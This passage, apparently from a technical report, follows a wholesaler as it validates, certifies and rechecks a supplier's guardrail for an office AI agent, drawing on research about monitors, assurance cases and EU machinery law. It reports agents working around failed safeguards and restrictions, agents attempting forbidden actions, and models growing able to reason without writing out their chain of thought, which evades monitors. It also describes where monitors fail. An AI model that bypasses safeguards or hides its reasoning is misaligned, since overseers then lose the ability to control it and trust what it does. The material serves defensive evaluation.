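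| Add a control in the kernel | Covers many other routes too | It cannot read content, so it can't tell a leak from a proper upload |
| Review the shell's log afterwards | The agent doesn't change | Staff may restore a deleted file but cannot recall a leaked one |

A guardrail that checks only the commands can miss their harmful side effects, as *Shall We Approve?* (2026) shows. Claude Code's auto mode allowed two commands that were exactly what the user had requested. One ran a compiled program that also overwrote source code, and the other updated a database but also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running each command in an isolated copy first and showing the approver its effects. Half of these approvals took at most 3.2 seconds, and 95% took at most 6.4 seconds, so most would fit within the office guardrail's ten-second limit.

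The wholesaler replaces the shell with a conversion tool, because it needs only the conversions. Like the pin that TAV added after Buncefield, this repair does not depend on anyone's judgment or memory. The new tool must be one of the 40 types in the safety manual. The wholesaler also has to trace the paths again, because a conversion program may be able to fetch a web address or run a script embedded in a document.

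### Staging harmful actions

The wholesaler now stages harmful actions with its own refund policy, file names and customers, using invented data and recipients it controls. It does not need to repeat the supplier's 1,628 test demands, because it only has to check that the guardrail works in its own system roughly as it did in the supplier's tests.

Fifty demands of each kind are enough to reveal a serious fault. A guardrail that catches 90% of data leaks should miss about five of 50 and has only about a 2.5% chance of missing ten or more, so ten misses would be a good reason to stop and investigate. If a missing input had reduced the detection rate to 60%, the test would almost certainly reveal it. But if the rate had fallen only to 85%, the guardrail would miss ten or more only about one time in five. For small differences, the wholesaler still depends on the supplier's larger test.

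### Delays, crashes and missing context

A block or a pause may not stop everything people expect it to. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five let a person approve an action before it runs, but in all five the pause held back only that action, while another action from the same step went ahead. In tasks Khan wrote to provoke the problem, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models. It did not happen in more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made one change at a time.

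At the wholesaler, an agent might mark goods as returned and request the refund in the same step. If the guardrail holds only the refund, the customer's record is left half changed, showing the return but not the refund, which violates the fourth condition. The wholesaler can test for this by delaying the guardrail's answer while the agent makes two calls at once.

Khan also found actions that took effect after the software had reported a timeout or a cancellation. The wholesaler therefore has to check in the payment system whether a cancelled refund went out. In one framework, resuming after an approval repeated the whole step, so a refund the agent had issued just before the pause could go out twice.

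Ordinary delays also add up. Zheng and colleagues measured about 0.6 seconds per check, or 7% of the time for tasks with about four checks each. At that speed, checking the wholesaler's 50 actions would add 30 seconds to each task.

To test what happens when the guardrail crashes, the wholesaler stops its server in the middle of a task and confirms that no call gets through. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a guardrail for robots, warns against software that carries out the model's original command when the checker has crashed. The guardrail it describes rejects ordinary actions after a crash but still permits a few emergency ones, such as stopping. An agent can't work while all its calls are blocked, so the wholesaler should also measure how long it is idle.

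When a protection fails, the agent may work around it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, gave agents tasks with a required safeguard, such as backing up a file before changing it. When the safeguard itself failed, the agents continued without it in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when a randomly chosen operation failed. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed its task, so a test that checked only task completion would have missed most of them.

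Missing context is harder to notice than a crash because the guardrail keeps returning decisions. To test for this, the wholesaler can withhold the refund policy, supply an outdated payment history, or cut a long command short, and check that the guardrail blocks the call. Delegation needs a separate test. Anthropic explains that when one agent hands work to another, the second agent's guardrail receives the first agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so anything in the instruction looks authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction at the handover, when it can still be identified as the agent's own choice.

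*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) offers a useful precaution for all these tests, which is to run every task once without the fault and once with it. Comparing the two runs helps separate the effect of the fault from mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

### Counting the agent's own demands

The wholesaler next replays 2,000 past tasks, about ten weeks' work or 100,000 actions, on copies of its systems. The guardrail records its verdicts but doesn't block anything. Because employees or earlier software completed the real tasks, staff can compare the agent's results with the original ones and investigate every difference. Suppose they find 10 destructive file operations, 15 data leaks and 25 wrong business actions, which is the profile of Agent B in the earlier comparison.

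If the wholesaler had counted only the guardrail's alarms, it would have gotten a misleading profile. The guardrail catches about half of wrong business actions, so the wholesaler would have seen 12 or 13 instead of 25 and underestimated the kind of harm it is least protected against.

Counting only the harm that occurred would also be misleading. In one set of tests in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent attempted forbidden actions in 82% of cases, but the actions took effect in only 41% because other controls stopped the rest. The wholesaler should count the attempts, since somebody may later remove one of those controls.

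Past tasks contain few rare events and probably no attacker who has studied the guardrail, so the wholesaler cannot use this profile to predict harm from a deliberate attack.

### How often the guardrail interrupts a task

The replay also gives the wholesaler its own false alarm rate. Suppose it is 0.4% of harmless actions, the same as in Anthropic's test of auto mode. This sounds negligible, but a task has about 50 actions. If false alarms are independent, the share of tasks with at least one is

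1 − 0.996⁵⁰ = 0.18.

The guardrail therefore wrongly interrupts about 18% of tasks, or 36 of the 200 each week. Under the eighth condition, the system ends a task after the second block. About 1.7% of tasks would have two or more false alarms, so the wholesaler would lose three or four harmless tasks a week. If false alarms tend to cluster in difficult tasks, the guardrail interrupts fewer tasks but the system ends more.

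Published false alarm rates are comparable only if they use the same unit, such as per run or per action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. If those runs had 50 actions each, a false alarm rate of only 0.7% per action would produce that figure.

Most alarms are false when demands are rare. If π is the share of actions that are demands, c the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

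πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

For the wholesaler, π is 0.0005, c is 0.718 and f is 0.004, so only 8% of alarms are true. The reviewer sees about 44 alarms a week, three or four of them real. Making the agent safer reduces this share further, because real alarms become rarer while false ones continue.

This makes it tempting to approve flagged actions without checking them properly. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission requests. The wholesaler can add a few staged harmful actions to the person's queue every month and count how many the person recognises.

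### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for a monitored system. They give each outcome a safety score and a score for how well the system does its job, called the mission score. Let S be the average safety score and M the average mission score over the situations that the system will meet. Then

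safety gain = S(with the monitor) − S(without it)

residual hazard = S(with a perfect component) − S(with the monitor)

availability cost = M(without the monitor) − M(with it).

The "perfect component" is an imaginary version of the monitored part that never makes a mistake. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the system without a monitor.

A supplier cannot calculate any of the three without the monitored component. The scores without the monitor depend entirely on that component, and the scores with the monitor depend on which mistakes the component makes and what happens after an alarm. Guerin and colleagues stress that the results apply only to one component in one setting.

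Researchers tested a safety monitor in a simulated car that had to brake for a pedestrian, and the results depended on whether they judged it on detection errors or on accidents. The monitor triggered an emergency stop if the camera image lost contrast or the detections looked implausible. It removed about three-quarters of the hazard and reduced availability by 6.5% when judged on how well it spotted the detector's errors. When judged on accidents, it removed only half of the hazard and reduced availability by 80%. An emergency stop ended the simulated drive, so a single false alarm could eliminate all the remaining driving time.

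False alarms can also cause harm directly. In another of their examples, a monitor checked emergency landing sites for a drone. Rejecting a good site was dangerous because there might not be another, and in some cases the safety gain was negative.

The wholesaler can score safety in money. Suppose a destructive file operation costs €500 to repair, a leak €5,000 and a wrong business action €100. Without the guardrail, the 50 demands in ten weeks would cost €82,500. With it, and with the shell gone, the expected cost of the misses is

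0.1 × €500 + 1.5 × €5,000 + 12.5 × €100 = €8,800.

The residual hazard is therefore €8,800 and the safety gain €73,700. The guardrail catches only 72% of the demands but prevents 89% of the cost, because it is better at catching the expensive ones. With the shell still open, the residual hazard would have been about €34,300, nearly four times as much. The guardrail also reduces availability, as about 35 of 2,000 tasks are lost and another 330 are delayed by up to four hours.

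### Measuring the agent and guardrail together

These figures assume that the agent makes the same attempts with the guardrail as without it. *SafeMCP* (2026) explains when this is reasonable. If a guardrail ends the task when it blocks something, recorded runs show what the guardrail would have done. But if the agent can continue after a block, it may do things that appear in no recording, so the integrator needs a live test. This applies to the office guardrail, which lets the agent continue after the first block.

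The agent may then find a safe alternative, give up or try something worse. Verma and colleagues saw no agent switch to a different unsafe call in 31 revised plans, but Anthropic has described agents that kept working around restrictions. In *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers compared 300 guarded runs with unguarded ones. In 55 of the guarded runs, the guardrail kept the agent from doing useful work, mostly because the agent abandoned tasks it could have completed safely. The reviewers also had a category for harmful behaviour that appeared only with the guardrail.

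Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, put one design around four agents. The guardrail predicts the consequences of an action, then either advises the agent or blocks the action until the agent revises it. On a set of office-like digital tasks, scores out of 100 changed as follows compared with no guardrail:

| Agent model | Safety, with advice | Safety, with blocking | Task completion, with blocking |
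|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −3.4 | +8.3 | −1.2 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +0.6 | +2.7 | +0.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −1.9 | +10.1 | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | +2.6 | +5.8 | −4.7 |

Advice made two of the agents less safe. Blocking made all four safer here, but on simulated household tasks it raised the share of tasks completed safely only for Gemini. The guardrail always used the same model as the agent, so the table does not separate the agent's effect from the guardrail's. Even so, a buyer could not have predicted one agent's gain from another's.

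In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), false alarms explain much of the drop in safe tasks completed when a guardrail is added. The agent completed 62% of its safe tasks without a guardrail, 59% with one that raised false alarms 3% of the time, and 45% with one that raised them 27% of the time.

The wholesaler therefore repeats the 2,000 tasks with blocking switched on. It expects about 14 misses and 35 lost tasks. If it finds 30 misses, chance is unlikely to be the cause, and it should check whether a condition has failed or an agent keeps trying after a block.

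### The decision

Suppose the repeated run agrees with the calculation. The wholesaler had decided beforehand that over ten weeks it could tolerate one destructive file operation, one leak and six wrong business actions. The guardrail alone would not meet these limits, even with the shell gone, because it would miss 1.5 leaks and 12.5 wrong business actions.

The wholesaler could reject it, but two restrictions would remove most of the excess. The mail server could deliver the agent's messages only to addresses already in the relevant customer's record. The agent could also prepare refunds without issuing them, and an employee would check each one against the accounts before paying it. Suppose another replay under these restrictions finds three attempted leaks and five wrong business actions:

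| Kind of harm | Limit for ten weeks | Expected misses, shell open | Expected misses, shell replaced | Expected misses, with restrictions | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive file operations | 1 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Data sent to outsiders | 1 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Wrong business actions | 6 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 5.3 |

The cautious estimate allows for the possibility that the replay had unusually few leaks by chance. Three leaks in 2,000 tasks are compatible with a true average of nearly eight, at 95% confidence, and the guardrail would miss 0.8 of those. All three cautious estimates are within the limits, so the wholesaler accepts the guardrail with both restrictions. A stricter firm might tolerate an average of only half a leak in ten weeks, and would need to replay about 8,000 tasks to show that the guardrail met that limit, even if leaks occurred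 at the same low rate.

The mail rule stops the obvious leaks, but the remaining ones, such as sending one customer another customer's invoice, may be harder to catch. The 90% rate may not apply to them, so the wholesaler should stage another 50 demands of this type as a last check before putting the guardrail into use.

Companies already restrict their use of guardrails in similar ways. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks every call personally when the agent works on live infrastructure. Gusto also sends its agents' tool traffic through a separate proxy with its own checks.

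### Joining the two safety arguments

The wholesaler now has to combine its own evidence with the supplier's. An assurance case, the general form of a safety case, sets out claims about a system with the argument and evidence for each. In a modular assurance case, each component's argument has its own module. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes a common notation in which a claim in one module can refer to a claim in another, and a "contract module" joins the two.

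European railways have a similar problem. *DEIS* (2021) notes that the train and trackside equipment of the European Train Control System (ETCS) often comes from different companies. The industry group UNISIG, whose members include Alstom and Siemens, publishes common requirements in *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023). The main hazard is that a train exceeds the safe speed or distance "as advised to ETCS". This definition relies on the assumption that somebody else makes sure ETCS receives the right limits. A guardrail that applies the refund policy it receives relies on a similar assumption that the policy is right.

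The EU's railway agency (ERA, 2022) states that the common specification cannot by itself guarantee a safe system, because it does not cover each country's own equipment or the interface to that equipment.

Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, show how to join the arguments for ETCS. The on-board and trackside modules each disclose only their main claim. A third module claims that the whole system is safe, cites the other two claims and links the terms and evidence that the two sides use. For the wholesaler, the joining module could look like this:

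| Claim | Who supports it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail reaches its three minimum rates if the nine conditions hold | Supplier | The supplier's module |
| The nine conditions hold | Wholesaler | Path tracing, staged demands and fault tests |
| The agent produces no more demands than the cautious estimates assume | Wholesaler | The replay under both restrictions |
| Other safeguards cover other harms | Wholesaler | Its analysis of what the agent could do |
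| Harm therefore stays within the limits | Wholesaler | The calculation and the test with blocking on |

The last claim needs its own argument. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) calls for one module for each contract and another for each "refinement", the step from the parts' guarantees to the whole system's guarantee. Wei, Kelly and colleagues likewise warn that safe parts do not guarantee a safe system, because the parts may depend on each other in subtle ways. For instance, the wholesaler's claim that someone examines every block within four hours depends on how many false alarms the guardrail raises.

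Linking the terms can also expose mistakes. The supplier may count only people outside the company as "outsiders", while the wholesaler must also hide salary data from most of its own staff. The 90% guarantee would then not cover a leak to a colleague, even if both modules use the term "data leak".

### What the certificate saves

The supplier's certificate may seem worthless if the wholesaler has to test the complete system anyway. Guerin and colleagues give this objection some support, since they consider it unrealistic to evaluate a safety-critical monitor without its application and the model it monitors. Experience with trains also supports it. According to *Towards the adoption of model-based engineering for the development of safety-critical systems* (2021), which describes practice at Siemens, every new trainset needs its own certification even if the manufacturer builds it from an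 existing platform.

But a system test is a poor way to measure how a guardrail handles rare demands. This agent would need nearly six years to perform the three million actions required to see 300 destructive file operations. The wholesaler could stage the demands instead, but that would repeat what the supplier has already done.

Aviation has an established way to divide this work. FAA's *AC 20-148* (2004), guidance from the US aviation regulator on reusable software, lets an integrator claim "full credit" or "partial credit" for requirements that the component's developer has already met. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) explains that the integrator may not even need to see the original work, as long as the code and its records have not changed. The integrator still has to show that the complete software and the aircraft comply. For the office guardrail, the credit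 might look like this:

| Work | Credit | What the wholesaler still does |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the fixed rules correct | Full | Confirms that it has the same version and permitted settings |
| Measuring detection of destructive file operations and data leaks | Nearly full | Stages 50 demands of each kind instead of 1,128 in total |
| Measuring detection of wrong business actions | Partial | Tests again with its own refund policy and records |
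| Measuring false alarms | Little | Measures its own rate |
| Tracing paths and testing faults | None | All of it, although the manual says what to look for |
| Estimating demands and deciding what harm to tolerate | None | All of it |

How much a firm saves therefore depends on what its agent does. A firm whose agent mainly files documents can rely on the supplier for most of the hard measurements. A firm whose agent only issues refunds gets little more than a 50% minimum for the harm that concerns it, and might do better writing fixed rules for its refund policy.

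## Deciding what to recheck after a change

The wholesaler accepted its guardrail based on evidence about one agent, with one model and one set of tools. If the AI company behind that agent replaces the model, the evidence describes a system that no longer exists, even though the guardrail is unchanged.

Suppose the new model answers more customers by email and attempts 12 leaks instead of three in ten weeks. The guardrail still catches 90% of them, as its supplier guaranteed, but the expected number of misses rises from 0.3 to 1.2, which exceeds the one miss the wholesaler had decided to tolerate. The detection rate can also fall, as it did in the driving simulation by Terrosi and colleagues when the driver improved.

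The person who makes a change often doesn't know that the guardrail depends on what they are changing. An administrator who connects a calendar to the agent may think of it only as a convenience. The wholesaler therefore needs a list of what its evidence covers: the versions of the agent's model and the guardrail, the policy, the tools, the permissions and the usual task length. Anyone who wants to change an item on the list should first tell the person responsible for the guardrail.

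### Seven changes and their tests

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model | The supplier has tested this model; the agent produces the expected demands; it reacts to a block as before | Supplier: test demands from the new model. Integrator: staged demands, then past tasks with blocking off and on |
| New tool | The guardrail covers every path; the tool is one of the 40 listed types | Path tracing, staged demands with the tool, and the false alarm rate |
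| New permission | The analysis of harms is complete; a miss costs what the integrator assumed | The harm analysis, the limits on tolerable harm, and past tasks that could use the permission |
| Longer tasks | The supplier tested records of this length; few harmless tasks reach the two-block limit | Staged demands late in long tasks, false alarms per task, and the reviewer's workload |
| Several agents together | The guardrail receives the user's own request; the two-block limit covers the whole task | Handovers, simultaneous calls, and a run of the complete group |
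| New guardrail version | The guaranteed detection rates, the speed and the permitted settings | Supplier: its full test. Integrator: old records, 50 staged demands of each kind, delays and crashes |
| New policy | The rules match the policy; the guardrail receives the records it now needs | Fixed rules, the labels on old test cases, and new cases on both sides of each changed rule |

How much a new agent model disrupts a guardrail depends on the guardrail's design. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, built a monitor that reads the agent's internal numerical state, so they had to fit it separately to each of six models. On one collection of attacks, it caught every attack with all six models. They had set its thresholds to flag about 10% of harmless runs, but the actual share ranged from 0% to 28%.

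A guardrail that reads only records of actions may transfer better. The one in *HazardAuditor* (2026) outperformed its rivals on records from four agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, though it still needed calibration with some underlying models. An integrator can reasonably hope for a similar result but still has to test for it.

New tools can reduce a detector's accuracy more than one might expect. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, hid the names of familiar tools from detectors they had trained. One detector raised false alarms on 4.5% of harmless records when it could recognize every tool, and on 73.7% when it could recognize none. Once about half of the tool calls used unfamiliar tools, the more elaborate detectors lost their advantage over a simple one that ignored tool names. Randomly hiding some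 names during training kept the false alarm rate between 5% and 7%. A buyer could ask whether the supplier trained its detector this way.

A new permission may make each miss matter more, even if the guardrail works exactly as before. The wholesaler's employees check every refund the agent prepares. If the firm drops that check after a few quiet months, it can again expect about 12.5 wrong business actions to get through in ten weeks, which is above the limit of six.

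Longer tasks affect both detection and false alarms. All four detectors in *StepShield* (2026) did worse at timely detection as records got longer. The language-model judge's score fell from 0.71 on records of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on records of 15 to 20. Giving the judge the whole history instead of the last five steps lowered its score slightly and nearly doubled its detection delay. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors were almost perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. Their short-session results did not predict this drop.

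The office guardrail checks one call at a time, so task length may matter less to its detection rate. But false alarms accumulate over a task, so at the wholesaler's false alarm rate, lengthening tasks from 50 actions to 200 would raise the share of harmless tasks that end early from about 1.7% to 19%.

Several agents working together can undermine the two-block limit. With a 90% detection rate, a single agent has a 19% chance of getting a leak through before it reaches the limit. If three agents share a task and each has its own count, they have six attempts between them, and the chance rises to 47%, assuming attempts succeed independently. The limit therefore has to apply to the total number of blocks across all agents on a task.

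A new guardrail version may keep the same instructions and rules but use a different language model. Abbasi and colleagues ran one published judge, AlignmentCheck, on two models. Replacing a Llama model with Claude Sonnet 5.5 reduced false alarms from 17% to 4% on one collection of records, with almost the same detection rate, but raised them from 22% to 31% on another. *HARDE* (2026) found that guidance tuned for one monitoring model caused large drops on two of three test collections when a weaker model used it. The supplier can't assume that a better model makes a better judge in every setting.

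A new policy can also require something that the guardrail was never designed to do. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) explains that most guard models check for forbidden actions. If the wholesaler requires the agent to warn a customer before closing an account, the guardrail could block the closure until it detects a warning. But if the new duty is to report every suspected fraud, the guardrail can't catch an agent that does nothing, because there is no proposed call to check.

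### Old records and old tasks

The wholesaler has kept the records of its first test, which cover 100,000 actions, including the 50 demands that staff found. It can feed the recorded calls to the guardrail, or have an agent repeat the same tasks on copies of the company's systems.

Feeding in recorded calls works well for a changed guardrail because both versions get identical inputs. If the versions disagree on 120 calls, staff review those 120 instead of all 100,000 verdicts, and separately check how many of the 50 known demands the new version catches. Fifty is too few to confirm the guaranteed rates, so the supplier still has to repeat its own test. The records also can't show what the agent would have done after the new version blocked a call that the old one allowed.

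The same exercise is almost worthless for a changed agent. The records contain the old agent's calls, so an unchanged guardrail will give much the same verdicts as before, however badly the new agent behaves. These results can give false reassurance, so testing the change requires running the new agent on the tasks.

Even that may not be enough, because a firm usually adopts a better model to give it harder work, which last year's tasks don't include.

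### Certificates whose conditions software checks

Tests before each change are of little use if nobody notices the change. Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IESE developed the conditional safety certificate, or "ConSert", which deals with this problem. According to *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015), Rushby proposed in 2008 that engineers carry out part of a certification while the system runs, and ConSerts followed in 2013.

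*WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a tractor and a baler, a machine that rolls cut hay into bales. The baler can control the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it. Manufacturers could not analyse every combination of tractor, baler and sensors because there are too many, so the products on sale worked only in fixed pairs.

A conditional certificate contains several levels of guarantee, ordered from best to worst. Each level has a logical formula for the conditions it requires, which can be guarantees from other machines or facts that a sensor can establish, such as the tractor's position. Experts check the whole argument in advance, as for an ordinary certificate. When a farmer connects the machines, software evaluates the formulas, starting with devices that depend on nothing else, and finds the best level that holds.

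In the example, a tractor that starts moving by itself could kill a bystander. Near houses, where people are often close by, preventing this requires a stricter integrity level than in a remote field. The baler therefore has three levels:

- full automation anywhere, if the other machines meet the stricter requirement
- full automation only in certain areas, if they meet the lower requirement and the position data confirm the location
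- very limited operation, without automatic steering or starting from standstill, which is always allowed

An office guardrail could have a similar certificate, but software can check only some of its nine conditions:

| Condition | What software can check while the agent works |
|---|---|
| Every relevant call passes through the guardrail | Partly, by comparing its log with the operating system's record |
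| The guardrail receives complete input | Format and length, and the date of the policy |
| Calls wait for an answer | Yes, by timing them |
| Delays and blocks do no harm | No |
| Other safeguards cover other harms | Only whether those safeguards are switched on |
| Languages and tools are on the list | Tools reliably, languages with some errors |
| The supplier has tested the agent's model, and the agent can't alter the guardrail | The reported model version, and whether the settings have changed |
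| The task ends after two blocks, and nobody trains the agent on the verdicts | The number of blocks, but not the training |
| A person examines each block within four hours | The time, but not the care taken |

The wholesaler could define a full level, a restricted level at which the agent only prepares messages and changes for employees to approve, and a default level at which it can only read. If the AI company switches the model overnight, the reported version no longer matches and the agent starts the next task at the restricted level. The agent should not change levels in the middle of a task, since that could leave a record half changed.

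Schneider and colleagues describe their certificates as a first step that still lacks maturity, and note that a mechanism such as the position check must itself be safe. The reliability of a model name depends on the company that reports it. Each condition must be either true or false, but a detection rate can decline gradually without any condition changing.

### Reviewing live cases until the answer is clear

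To detect a gradual decline, someone must review live work and count misses. An ordinary test fixes the number of cases in advance, but a firm watching a new model wants to stop early if the guardrail is clearly failing. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies a classic solution, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, to agents. After each case, the tester decides whether to pass, fail or continue testing.

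Suppose the guardrail should miss 10% of data leaks, and a miss rate of 25% would be unacceptable. The tester accepts a 5% risk of failing a guardrail that misses 10%, and a 5% risk of passing one that misses 25%. A miss is 2.5 times as likely under the bad rate as under the good one, and a catch is 0.75/0.90 times as likely. Adding the logarithms of these ratios gives a score after m misses and c catches:

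m ln(0.25/0.10) + c ln(0.75/0.90) = 0.916m − 0.182c.

The guardrail passes when the score falls to −2.94 and fails when it reaches +2.94, because ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Here are three possible courses of the test:

| Leaks that the guardrail misses | Score at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.10 | Passes after 17 leaks |
| The 8th and the 20th | −3.09 | Passes after 29 leaks |
| The 2nd, 4th, 5th and 7th | +3.12 | Fails after 7 leaks |

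If the true miss rate is 10%, the test needs just under 40 leaks on average, compared with about 70 for a fixed-size test with the same risks. If the true rate is between 10% and 25%, the test may end in a pass or a fail and usually takes longer.

Finding 40 leaks is the hard part, because reviewers must examine complete tasks. The guardrail's alarms reveal only the leaks it caught. Before it was restricted, the wholesaler's agent attempted 15 leaks in 2,000 tasks. At that rate, finding 40 would take more than 5,000 tasks, or about half a year of reviewing everything the agent does. If 40 similar firms adopted the same model and sent their results to the supplier, each would have to review only about 130 tasks, but a good pooled result could hide one firm where the guardrail does badly. A single firm can stage leaks instead, which is much faster, but staged leaks may be easier to catch than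 the new model's own.

Each update also brings another chance of a wrong decision. If ten unacceptable versions were tested, each with a 5% risk of passing, the probability that at least one would pass is about 40%. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses this problem for AI systems that analyse data such as drug trial results. It divides one small allowance for error among all future updates. If the guardrail's testers allowed a 0.5% risk of wrongly passing each of ten updates, the total risk would be at most 5%. A guardrail with no misses would then need 29 catches to pass instead of 17, which is fairly little extra testing for the added protection.

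The test ends once the guardrail passes or fails. For monitoring that continues afterwards, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points to confidence sequences, ranges for an unknown rate that remain valid no matter when someone checks them or stops monitoring.

### The declining visibility of reasoning

Some assumptions weaken across the whole industry. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. The office guardrail doesn't read it, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that when one AI agent monitors another, it typically reviews both the other agent's actions and its chain of thought. The supplier of such a monitor assumes that the chain of thought reveals what the agent is doing.

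*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that this might depend on how companies currently train their models. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still presented models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. According to Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI reported that September that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had much more control over its reasoning than its predecessors and was much harder to monitor through it. A safety manual that relied on the March finding would have been out of date within six months.

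*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the institute's report of 2 December, found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. One measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing down any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous maximum of about six minutes. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

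OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examines the causes. Models that predict text better can solve more problems without written reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can give the model more control over what it writes, as can training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect indicators of how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

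Developers may be able to counteract this with extra training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), such training helped with all three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. However, only the agent's developer can apply it, so a monitor's supplier can't rely on it being done.

The supplier can measure how much its monitor depends on the reasoning text by testing the monitor on the same demands with and without that text. Davies and Bearman want AI developers to publish this difference for their models, along with four other indicators. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of the five, but not all. Until developers publish all five, a cautious supplier would guarantee only the detection rate that its monitor reaches from actions alone, and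 would measure any added benefit from the reasoning again with each new model.

### The cost of rechecking and the case for fixed versions

Suppose a full recheck costs the wholesaler €7,000 and takes 140 hours, mostly spent comparing the results of 2,000 tasks. Under the earlier assumptions about what each kind of harm costs, the guardrail prevents about €18,700 of harm in ten weeks with both restrictions in place. Rechecking once a quarter is clearly worthwhile, but rechecking every month would cost €7,000 to protect a benefit of about €8,100.

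Models can change faster than that. Davies and Guest circulated the first version of the study on monitoring reasoning in July 2026, and Davies and Bearman had to update it with developments through October, including GPT-6 Astra. If the wholesaler repeated only 200 tasks after each update, it would expect to see 0.3 leaks, so it would notice only a drastic change. Suppliers can save their customers some of the work by testing each popular model once, but they can't estimate how many demands a model will produce in a particular office.

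Alternatively, the wholesaler can keep the agent on a fixed model version, if the AI company offers one. The evidence then stays relevant for longer, and the wholesaler can choose when to recheck. It can also test a new version beside the old one and go back if the new one does badly. The supplier should also keep the model behind its judge on a fixed version, or the guardrail could change without a new version number.

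Staying on a fixed model version has drawbacks. The newer model might make fewer mistakes or resist planted instructions better, so keeping the old one can be more dangerous. The AI company may withdraw the old version at short notice. A firm that skips several versions will face a larger change when it does move, and will find it harder to tell what caused a new problem. Customers, documents and attackers also keep changing even if the model stays the same.

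A sensible compromise for the wholesaler is to keep the version fixed between quarterly updates, recheck at each one, and review a few live tasks every week. If a security problem forces an earlier update, the agent can work at the restricted level until the wholesaler finishes the tests.

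## Who certifies and who answers for the result

The wholesaler and its supplier have so far divided the work by agreement. For some safety components sold in the European Union, the law sets part of that division and specifies who must check the result. Private companies also certify AI agents. The law doesn't require a certificate for the office guardrail, and the private schemes certify something else.

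### Safety software for machines

The main law for machines is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive of 2006. Under this law, software counts as a safety component if its maker intends it to perform a safety function in a machine and sells it separately, if its failure would endanger people, and if the machine can run without it. A guardrail that stops an agent from steering a warehouse robot into a worker could qualify. The office guardrail does not qualify, because the law defines machinery as having at least one moving part.

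Manufacturers can assess most products themselves. For six categories, they have to involve a notified body, which is an independent assessor approved by a national authority. One of these categories is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The notified body can check each unit, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examine a design and leave the manufacturer to ensure that later copies match it.

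The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, points out that the term could cover only software that keeps learning after its sale, or also the far more common kind that learns during development and then stays fixed. A language-model judge is normally the second kind. Its supplier might be able to certify it alone under the narrow reading, although a fixed judge can miss a demand just as easily as one that is still learning. A cautious supplier would therefore go to a notified body until someone settles the question.

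The Machinery Regulation also limits how much a manufacturer can rely on its manual for safety. The manufacturer has to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour. People predictably forget to fit padlocks, so a supplier in TAV's position could not rely on an instruction to fit one if a better design would remove the need for a padlock.

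Some of the required records would help an investigator find out whether an assumption held. Machines must be able to log the versions of safety software installed on them and keep that log for five years. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour, it must also be able to record data on the software's safety decisions and keep that data for a year.

### Guardrails under the AI Act

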